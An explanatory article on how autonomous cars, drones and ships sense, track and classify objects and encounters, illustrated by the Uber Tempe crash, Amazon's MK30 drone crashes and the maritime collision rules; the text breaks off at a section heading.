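# How autonomous cars, drones and ships classify situations and choose responses, and how responsibility moves from the human operator to the system

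## Background: the steps of a decision and who performs them

Autonomous vehicles are cars, aircraft and ships in which software does some or all of the work of a driver, pilot or watch officer. Civilian examples include driverless taxis, delivery and inspection drones, and cargo ships that software steers while a person aboard or ashore monitors it. These vehicles differ greatly in size and speed, but in all of them the system repeatedly senses its surroundings, interprets what it has sensed, chooses a response and carries it out.

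A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it would reach an object that its sensors pick up 40 metres ahead in a little under three seconds. In that time the software has to detect that something is in the lane, determine whether it is a plastic bag or a child's bicycle, choose between braking, swerving and driving over it, and operate the brakes or steering.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second may meet a light aircraft coming the other way at 50. If the drone's sensors detect the aircraft 1.5 kilometres away, about 23 seconds remain before the two could collide. In that time, the software has to tell whether the object is an aircraft or a bird, judge whether the two paths will cross, and turn or descend if necessary. The pilot may be far away, looking at a screen.

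On a cargo ship making 15 knots, the object is a radar echo six nautical miles away, which turns out to be another ship approaching at the same speed. The two will meet in twelve minutes. A large ship can need a mile or more to stop and is slow to turn, so a person or the system must decide early which way to go, but there is still time to call the master to the bridge. In the car, which has only three seconds, a person can help only if they are already watching the road.

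### The four stages

The usual way to divide a decision into steps comes from human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four classes of function. Information acquisition is sensing, whether by cameras, radar or a lookout's eyes. Information analysis turns the raw readings into a picture of what is there and a prediction of what it will do next. Decision and action selection picks a response, and action implementation carries it out by controlling the rudder, rotors or brakes.

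The model added the idea that designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An older and much-cited scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, has a single sequence of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. A single level cannot describe a ship whose radar automates the first two stages, by tracking other vessels and sounding an alarm when one will pass too close, while an officer performs the last two, by deciding what to do and giving the helm order. A simple camera drone can have the opposite arrangement, flying a programmed route automatically but relying on its pilot to notice a helicopter.

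Situation classification means deciding, from sensor data and the system's own condition, which kind of situation the vehicle is in and which rules and responses apply. It belongs mostly to the second stage but strongly influences the third. The system's own condition matters as much as its surroundings. For example, a bag in the lane is a different situation for a car with a failed radar than for the same car in working order.

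Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who used to look out of the window and now monitors a system that keeps watch has a new job, with its own coordination demands. They therefore proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

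The same four stages have since appeared in the rules for shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has adopted a voluntary safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), defines a "control action" as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Any one of these stages is enough, so software that only watches and interprets, and leaves the steering to an officer, performs control actions. But a ship counts as a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform, so more automation alone is not enough.

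### Levels for cars

SAE International, an association of engineers, classifies driving automation in road vehicles on a numbered scale, most recently in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale is based on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task does not include choosing the destination or departure time. A feature's level depends on how much of the task it performs, who takes over when it cannot continue, and whether it works everywhere or only in certain conditions.

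| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
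| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online explanation of the SAE standard, gives a test for it: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, which can feel like being driven, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to supervise throughout and respond to the rest. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only from Level 3 upwards, where the system performs the whole driving task while it is on.

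A person in a Level 3 car need not supervise it, but must be what SAE International calls receptive. The standard compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. The person behind the wheel may be asleep, and if the motorway ends and no one takes over, the car stops safely by itself. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) starts from them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach.

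One reason the scale regularly misleads people is that it counts only sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking senses an obstacle, classifies it, decides to brake and brakes before the driver reacts, yet a car with no other automation is still at Level 0. The scale shows whose job it is to drive, but it is a poor guide to whether a machine ever makes a decision alone.

Nobody can tell a car's level from its behaviour. Two cars might drive identically for an hour, one at Level 2 and one at Level 4. They differ in the role that the manufacturer designed for the person inside and described in the instructions. A car can also have several features at different levels, so its level may change during a trip.

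### Functions for ships, intervention for drones

IMO's new Code describes a ship function by function, whereas an earlier IMO review of its treaties used four overall degrees of autonomy. For each mode of operation, the description must identify which functions are autonomous and which are under remote control, which "agents" (people or software) perform them, which agents supervise, and where those agents are.

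Navigation alone has four parts: voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collision and grounding, and the execution and monitoring of the route. Any of these may be autonomous while people perform the others, and the division can change during a voyage. A ship might leave harbour with officers doing everything and then, in open water, hand lookout and collision avoidance to software supervised from a centre ashore. A single autonomy level would be wrong for that ship during part of the voyage. A function-by-function description avoids this problem but is harder to summarise, and comparing two ships means reading two sets of documents.

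SAE excludes trip planning from the driving task, whereas IMO treats voyage planning as a function that software may perform. The ship's master must approve the plan, and any change to it, before the software can use it.

No single scale for drones has the standing that SAE's has for road vehicles. European Union rules from 2019 classify drone flights mainly by risk, and call a flight "autonomous" only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. The pilot's role therefore depends largely on the link to the drone and on whether the pilot can see it. When the drone is within sight, the pilot can do the sensing and much of the analysis by eye. When it is out of sight, it needs some way to detect and avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board to see them.

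The word "autonomous" has different meanings for drones and ships. Under the EU's definition, a drone flight is not autonomous if the pilot could still take over, even if the drone flies the whole route and avoids obstacles by itself. Under the ship Code, a process is autonomous when it can determine control actions without human intervention in specified conditions, but people must still have the means to override it. SAE International advises against using the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving". The four stages are a safer basis for comparing cars, drones and ships, because we can identify who senses, who analyses, who decides and who acts in each.

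### Limits and what lies beyond them

No autonomous car, drone or ship works everywhere. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including place, weather, time of day, traffic and the state of the equipment. SAE gives the example of a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the paint has worn off for a short stretch, the system relies on its digital map and the car in front. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it asks the person to take over. The system therefore has to judge, to some extent, where its domain ends.

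A ship carries many such systems, each with its own design domain. IMO uses the term "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the entire vessel, including those design domains. If fog blinds the cameras, the camera system is outside its domain, but the ship can stay within its envelope if radar and a lower speed make up for the loss. The ship is then in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If it cannot stay within the envelope, it has to enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, and contingency plans cover anything worse. A ship outside its envelope that has not reached a fallback state can be in what IMO calls an "unsafe state", which could lead directly to an accident unless someone corrects it.

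Fallback is what happens when a system can no longer continue normal operation. For cars, the aim is usually to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In one SAE example, a Level 4 car that suffers a failure in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. Up to Level 3, a person is responsible for reaching that condition, although some Level 3 systems can do it themselves in certain circumstances, such as when a clear shoulder is available. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that a global regulation on automated driving had been approved. The regulation calls the goal a "mitigated risk condition".

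The definition does not transfer easily to drones and ships, because a drone that stops its motors falls and a ship that stops its engine drifts. The IMO therefore leaves fallback states to be defined for each design. It asks that these states protect life, other ships and the sea, and that being in one should not create an intolerable risk.

### Three meanings of "responsible"

One of SAE's examples shows how broad the meaning of "responsible" can be. A Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant, a person elsewhere who can advise the car but does not steer it, looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Suppose the bag is actually full of bricks and the collision injures a passenger.

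Under SAE's scheme, the automated driving system performs the whole driving task, even while a remote assistant helps it. Legal liability, meaning who must answer to a court or pay compensation, is a separate matter. Depending on local law, it could fall on the company that runs the car, its manufacturer or the assistant's employer. Moral blame is separate from both and depends on what a person knew, could have known and could have done. An assistant who glanced at the picture and guessed may deserve blame. One who looked carefully at a blurred image probably does not, and in that case it is far from obvious that anyone does.

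Official texts use "responsible" in more than one of these senses. IMO's Code defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". This is responsibility for a task, and a computer can have it. The Code also calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may be aboard or, if the ship carries nobody, in a control centre ashore. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one holds it at any moment. This duty of command is much closer to legal liability, though other law determines who compensates whom after a collision. Software can therefore be responsible for avoiding a collision while the master is responsible for the ship.

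SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have different meanings in a statute. It assigns the technical role regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead is still the driver in SAE's scheme, but is neglecting the role.

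## From sensor readings to classified objects

The sensors on the car that stopped for a bag in its lane could measure the bag's distance and size, but not whether it was empty. Software has to infer such facts from patterns of light and echoes, and engineers call this part of the system perception. Perception covers sensing and analysis, the first two of the four stages, and every later decision depends on its output.

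### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | Darkness, glare, fog, a dirty lens; one camera alone gives no direct distance |
| Lidar | Distance in many directions, by laser pulse | Heavy rain, fog, dust; very dark or mirror-like surfaces; thin objects |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the sensor, by radio wave | Coarse detail; unwanted echoes from waves, bridges and metal objects |
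| Satellite positioning | The vehicle's own position and speed | Tunnels, tall buildings, jamming, counterfeit signals |
| Inertial sensors | The vehicle's own acceleration and rate of turn | Small errors that add up over time |
| Sonar | Distance by sound: depth under a ship, or obstacles close to a car | Bubbles and noise in water; a range of a few metres in air |
| AIS (automatic identification system) | Nothing directly: it receives the identity, position, course and speed that other ships broadcast | Boats without a transponder; transponders that are off or send wrong data |

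Lidar and radar both measure distance by timing an echo. A laser pulse takes about two thirds of a microsecond to reach an object 100 metres away and return. A lidar unit builds a three-dimensional picture by sending pulses in all directions. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of up to 300 metres for the lidar on the company's fifth-generation taxis.

Radar gives a blurrier picture but, according to Waymo (2020), works even in rain, fog and snow. It also measures speed instantly from the shift in the echo's frequency, but only motion towards or away from the sensor causes that shift. A person walking straight across the road ahead causes almost none, so the system has to work out their sideways speed from how their position changes over time.

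Satellite positioning and inertial sensors compensate for each other's weaknesses. Inertial sensors keep working in a tunnel, but an accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high will put the estimated position 18 metres off after a minute. Many cars therefore rely on neither for their exact position on the road. Uber's test cars in 2018 used satellite positioning only to find their starting position when the system was switched on. After that, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, they matched what their sensors detected against a detailed map Uber had recorded in advance.

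An AIS message is a ship's report about itself, and kayaks and drifting containers don't send them. The position in the message usually comes from the sending ship's satellite receiver, so jamming in a strait can corrupt both a ship's own position and the AIS positions of its neighbours. Radar still gives correct distances and bearings during the jamming.

Thin objects are a particular problem for drones. If neighbouring laser beams are a tenth of a degree apart, the gap between them is 5 centimetres wide at 30 metres, and a cable one centimetre thick can lie in it undetected. An Amazon drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 while rising from a customer's backyard, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. A year later, Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that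 another had hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage near Detroit before getting tangled in power lines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, is still investigating the Detroit crash, so nobody can yet say whether the sensors missed the cable or the software misinterpreted the sensor data.

### Which sensors the vehicles carry

Car makers disagree about how many kinds of sensor they need. Waymo (2024) presented a sixth-generation suite of 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500 metres. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and according to Electrek, the new suite has 42% fewer sensors overall. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was starting driverless operation with the new suite, which it also expects to use in cities with extreme winter weather.

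Tesla uses only cameras. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" and an unnecessary expense in 2019. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe, and added that a statistical comparison is impossible without comparable safety metrics.

Engineers can make the technical argument without such statistics, but they would need them to settle it. A camera-only car has to infer every distance from images, and it has no other kind of measurement to fall back on if low sun blinds its cameras. A car with three kinds of sensor costs more, and its software has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree, which it can get badly wrong.

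Weight limits which sensors a drone can carry. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which carries parcels of up to about 2.3 kilograms, uses cameras to find a clear landing spot and lidar to measure its own height. A large ship doesn't have this limit, and it already has radar, AIS, satellite positioning, a compass and an echo sounder for its crew. Developers of autonomous ships typically add daylight and infrared cameras, and sometimes lidar for berthing. The cameras help detect small wooden or plastic boats, whose weak radar echoes can disappear among the echoes from waves.

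### From detections to tracks

The first step is detection. Several times a second, software searches the latest frame (a camera image or a set of lidar points or radar echoes) for possible objects. Current systems usually use a neural network, which gives each candidate a position, a size and a score for how likely it is to be a real object. Developers set a threshold score, and the software ignores candidates that fall below it. Lowering the threshold lets the software detect more real objects, but it also mistakes more reflections and shadows for objects.

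A detection describes one instant. To find out how an object is moving, the software has to match detections of it across frames, a step called association. It keeps a running estimate, or track, for each object, predicts where the object should be now, and looks for a new detection nearby. If it finds one, it updates the track. If a detection fits no track, the software starts a new one, and it deletes any track that goes without detections for long enough. Wrong matches corrupt the estimates of speed and direction. If two cyclists cross paths and the software swaps them, each appears to have changed direction abruptly.

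Suppose a tracker predicts that a cyclist is 40 metres ahead, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 1 metre, and lidar then measures 42 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking, combines the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here K = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 41.6 metres. This is closer to the lidar reading than to the prediction because the lidar reading was more precise. The new standard deviation is about 0.45 metres, smaller than that of either input.

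The simplest kind of fusion uses the same formula to add a second sensor. Lidar corrects the track's distance, the camera its direction and radar its speed. Alternatively, a single neural network can combine the raw data from all the sensors. This can reveal an object too faint for any one sensor to detect, but makes it harder to find out afterwards which sensor caused an error. Either way, the gain in precision depends on the sensors having different errors, and two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen will have similar ones.

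The track also needs a class, such as vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and a well-designed system keeps a probability for each. If the probabilities so far are 60% vehicle, 30% cyclist and 10% pedestrian, and the next image is four times as likely to come from either a cyclist or a pedestrian as from a vehicle, multiplying and rescaling gives 27%, 55% and 18%. The most likely class has changed from vehicle to cyclist in one frame, although the object itself has not changed. The chance that it is a pedestrian has also nearly doubled, but a planner that receives only the label "cyclist" does not get that information.

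Finally, the software predicts how each object will move. The simplest method assumes the object will continue in a straight line at its current speed, which works for about a second. Errors grow with time. If the speed estimate is off by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is off by 1.5 metres after three seconds. For longer predictions, the software uses the object's class, because vehicles tend to follow their lane while pedestrians may cross it. Ships change course so slowly that the straight-line method can work for minutes.

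RoboticLab's *General Concepts of Architecture for Autonomous Systems* places perception in a layer between the sensor drivers and the planner, with each layer passing its results to the next. The planner receives a list of objects, each with a position, velocity, size, class, predicted path and, ideally, the uncertainty of each value. It works only from this list, so it cannot take into account an object that is missing from it.

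### False alarms and delay

Every detector sometimes reports an object that is not there. A detector that runs at 10 frames a second and makes this error in 1% of frames produces about 360 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard for each one would be unusable, and other cars would hit it from behind.

The software can reduce false alarms by responding only to an object that appears in three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That makes 0.036 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every 28 hours of driving. Waiting for the two extra frames delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres.

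But errors in successive frames are not independent. A reflection in a wet road or a cloud of steam over a manhole is still there a tenth of a second later, and the same software will probably misread it again. Suppose that after one false frame the chance of another is 50% instead of 1%. The expected number of runs of three false frames per hour is then 36,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 90, which is 2,500 times the figure for independent errors. Waiting for more frames does little to correct a persistent error. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more, because steam that looks solid to lidar hardly affects radar.

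Detectors also miss real objects in some frames. If a detector finds a real pedestrian in 90% of frames, the chance of three detections in a row is only 73%, so more than a quarter of the time the wait is longer than 0.2 seconds. Accepting two frames out of three raises that chance to 97%, but if errors are independent, it allows about 11 false alarms an hour. Developers have to balance quick detection against false alarms, and the right balance depends on the vehicle. A marine radar that turns 24 times a minute gives a new picture every 2.5 seconds. A ship at 15 knots travels about 39 metres while waiting for three pictures, which is trivial when the other vessel is six nautical miles away.

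### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by an experimental system from Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used Uber's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no sensor failure. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

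| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (by lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
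| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds |

The system therefore had her on its list of objects for more than five seconds, but it failed to predict where she was going. Uber's software assigned typical goals by class, so it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no set goal either. The software could use their measured motion to predict a crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one.

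Each time the class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A pedestrian's sideways speed has to be calculated from successive positions, so every change of class discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When a class lasted briefly, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had a little history again, but it still predicted that she would move along the lane because of the goal it assumed for her. A tracker that attaches the history to the object and treats the class as one uncertain property of it would have kept the evidence, however it classified her.

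At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room for that maneuver.

Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before responding if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. This "action suppression" gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The trade-off was the same as in waiting for three frames, but the delay was five times as long, and the car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

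No alert sounded when the one-second suppression began. The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. When the suppression ended, the system could apply full permitted braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Braking would not have prevented it, so the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

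The lost second mattered less than it first appears, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 55 km/h, or to about 28 km/h if the full 7 m/s² had been available immediately. More time was lost earlier, in the four seconds when the system was tracking the woman but predicting the wrong path.

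The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but it criticised Uber for removing other protections as well. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two sources. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates the system's performance. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy on a closed course, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

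Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing there in the middle of the block.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the suppression step, let the car brake even if that could only make a collision less severe, and raised the jerk limit, which caps how quickly braking can increase, to 20 m/s³. In Uber's own simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed a car has more time to check and an unnecessary stop does less harm, so the result is little evidence of whether the suppression had been needed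 at 72 km/h.

### Amazon's drones and the ground that was not there

A vehicle also has to classify its own state, and for a drone the most basic distinction is between flying and landed. If the drone classifies itself as landed, its motors should stop. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones stopped their motors in flight, four minutes apart, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. They crashed from heights of 66 and 56 metres, and nobody was hurt.

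*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025, reprinted from Bloomberg) reported from NTSB documents that faulty lidar readings had led the software to treat the drones as if they were on the ground. A recent software update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar. In a statement quoted in *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (DroneDJ, 2025), the NTSB confirmed that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" because of an incorrect altitude reading.

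The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg described the drones as flying through light rain, whereas FLYING reported that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. A copy of the official record, in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but that depends on visibility and cloud, so it does not rule out a shower. The record gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and the resulting loss of engine power.

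Bloomberg also reported that Amazon left squat switches off the MK30. These are metal prongs under a drone's body that are pushed in when it touches the ground. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two of them as well as lidar, and one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27's software registered a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Three people familiar with the matter said that a backup of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

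The switches work by contact, so neither rain nor a lidar update would affect them. In mid-air neither prong is pressed, so the switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading two to one, assuming that Amazon had kept the same voting rule on the new drone and that the switches were working. The official probable cause does not mention the switches, so their absence remains a plausible contributing factor but not an official finding.

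Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found other ways to do what the switches did, and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. It is unclear why Amazon removed the switches. Engineers often remove parts to save weight and money, and one source pointed out that the MK27 was designed to land in customers' backyards, while the MK30 drops its parcels from about four metres up. But the MK30 still has to land when it returns to base, as both drones were about to do.

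In January 2025 Amazon paused its drone deliveries because, it said, dust, which is common around Phoenix, could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor. It described this problem as separate from the crashes. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reported that the company had tested its changes in more than 5,000 flights before resuming service that spring with the FAA's approval. Amazon says the drones now use several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. It declined to tell Bloomberg how the altitude system works, so outsiders cannot judge how independent those inputs are. If two of them depend on light passing through the same air, dust could cause errors in both.

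## Classifying the encounter and deciding who must give way

The planner's list gives the position and velocity of every object. Software uses these to calculate whether another craft will come too close, then decides which rule applies and therefore which of the two must give way. The calculation is the same for ships and aircraft, but ships have the most detailed rules for deciding who gives way.

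### The closest point of approach

Let r be the other craft's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If neither changes course or speed, the relative position after time t is r + vt, and the squared distance between them is

|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

Here r·v is the dot product: multiply the two east components, multiply the two north components, and add the results. The distance is smallest where the derivative, 2(r·v) + 2t|v|², equals zero. This gives the time to the closest point of approach and the distance at that time:

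t = −(r·v) / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, 3.5 nautical miles to its east and 4 to its north, is heading west at 9 knots. In east and north components, the second ship's position relative to the first is r = (3.5, 4), and its relative velocity is v = (−9, 0) − (0, 12) = (−9, −12). Then r·v = −31.5 − 48 = −79.5 and |v|² = 81 + 144 = 225, so the ships are closest after t = 79.5 / 225 = 0.353 hours, or 21.2 minutes. The relative position is then (0.32, −0.24), so the distance d between them is 0.4 nautical miles, about 740 metres.

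A negative t means the two craft have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, they have the same velocity, so the distance between them never changes and t is undefined. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, use the same definitions in three dimensions for Amazon's drones.

Officers have long used a simpler test: if the compass bearing of an approaching ship hardly changes, the two ships are on course to collide. In the example, the bearing moves only from 41° to 45° in the first ten minutes, while the distance falls from 5.3 to 2.8 miles.

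An error of one knot in the other ship's tracked speed can make a near miss look like a comfortable pass. If the other ship is making 10 knots, the two will pass 0.13 miles apart, but if it is making 8, they will pass 0.69 miles apart.

The software also needs a threshold for "too close". *AIS data-driven MAAC-Stackelberg multi-ship cooperative collision avoidance algorithm* counts two ships as having an encounter if t is positive and d is less than three times the length of the longer ship. The example is therefore an encounter if the longer ship is 300 metres long, which makes the limit 900 metres, but not if it is 200 metres long, which makes the limit 600 metres.

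### Duties under the collision regulations

Seagoing vessels follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. Under IMO's new Code, autonomous ships are expected to comply with them too. *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), from the US ocean agency NOAA, reprints the full text. When two ships can see each other, five of the rules mostly determine what each must do.

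| Rule | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13, overtaking | A vessel coming up on another from more than 22.5° behind its beam | The overtaking vessel keeps out of the way until it is past and clear |
| 14, head-on | Two power-driven vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
| 15, crossing | Two power-driven vessels whose courses cross | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and avoids crossing ahead |
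| 16, give-way | The vessel that must keep out of the way | Takes early and substantial action |
| 17, stand-on | The other vessel | Keeps its course and speed, at least at first |

In the worked example, the other ship is 41° to starboard of own ship's bow and the courses cross at right angles, so Rule 15 applies and own ship gives way. If own ship kept its course and speed, it would cross half a mile ahead of the other ship, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid if circumstances allow. The usual response is to turn to starboard and pass behind.

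A ship's beam is the direction at right angles to its bow, so 22.5° behind the beam is 112.5° from the bow, measured on the ship in front. The navigation lights use the same angle. Each coloured sidelight shines from dead ahead round to 112.5° on its own side, and the white sternlight covers the remaining 135°. At night, an officer who can see a ship's sternlight but neither sidelight is overtaking it. Software with a good enough camera could apply the same test.

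Rule 17 is hard to program because the stand-on vessel's duty changes as the ships get closer. At first it must hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must do so once the other vessel's action alone can no longer prevent a collision. The software therefore has to judge the other ship's intentions from its track, but a large ship may have been turning for a while before its track changes noticeably.

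Who must give way also depends on the type of vessel. Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel generally gives way to one that is fishing with nets, sailing or unable to manoeuvre. A yacht crossing from a cargo ship's port side must give way if its engine is driving it, even with the sails up, but the cargo ship must give way if the yacht is using sails alone. The yacht may look almost identical on camera in both cases.

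These rules apply only when the vessels can see each other. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has the right to stand on. A ship that detects another by radar alone must determine whether there is a risk of collision and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. The software therefore has to classify the visibility before it classifies the encounter.

### Choosing numbers for words

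The regulations contain few numbers and instead use terms such as "nearly reciprocal" courses, action in "ample time", passing at a "safe distance" and "good seamanship". *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that such terms have no standard quantitative definitions and describes attempts to handle them with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees instead of a yes or no. For example, a ship 7° off the bow might count as 60% head-on.

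Programmers who use sharp limits set them differently. In *Staying on Spec* (2026), an approach is head-on if it comes from within 10° either side of the bow. The AIS-based scheme allows only 5° and also requires the ships' headings to differ by 165° to 195° and their speeds to be within about 20% of each other. Its crossing category starts at 15° off the bow, and any encounter that fits no category counts as a "safe encounter".

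Read literally, this formula would class two ships meeting bow to bow at 12 and 18 knots as safe, because one is 50% faster. Rule 14 has no speed condition, and adding numerical conditions to a rule can easily create gaps. The scheme then subdivides encounters by bearing, which may catch cases like this one.

Under the regulations, a vessel in doubt about whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does. Likewise, if it is unsure whether it is overtaking another vessel, or whether it is meeting one head-on, it must assume that it is. Software can follow this rule if it tracks the uncertainty in its estimates. If the head-on limit is 5° and the bearing estimate could be wrong by 3°, the software can treat any estimate up to 8° as head-on.

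"Good seamanship" is more difficult because it means what experienced seafarers would do, and Rule 2 allows departures from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Lighthouse (2023), a Swedish maritime research centre, concluded that building such judgement into software would require machine learning and a massive amount of data. It also defended the vague wording, which lets one set of rules work for very different ships and conditions. Fixed numbers would make compliance easier to check, but a distance that is safe for a ferry may be far too short for a loaded tanker.

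A sharp limit also makes the classification unstable. If a ship swings a few degrees either way in a swell, an encounter near the limit can switch between head-on and crossing every few seconds. Sabatino and Zaccone (2026) call this "classification instability" in *A robust COLREG Meta-Classification system for autonomous ships in two-vessel encounter scenarios* and propose giving the software a memory of how the encounter began. Rule 13 already requires this for overtaking vessels, which keep that status even if the bearing later changes. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, because it dropped an object's history whenever the object's class changed. However, a memory can also preserve an early mistake.

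### Several ships at once, and how well classifiers do

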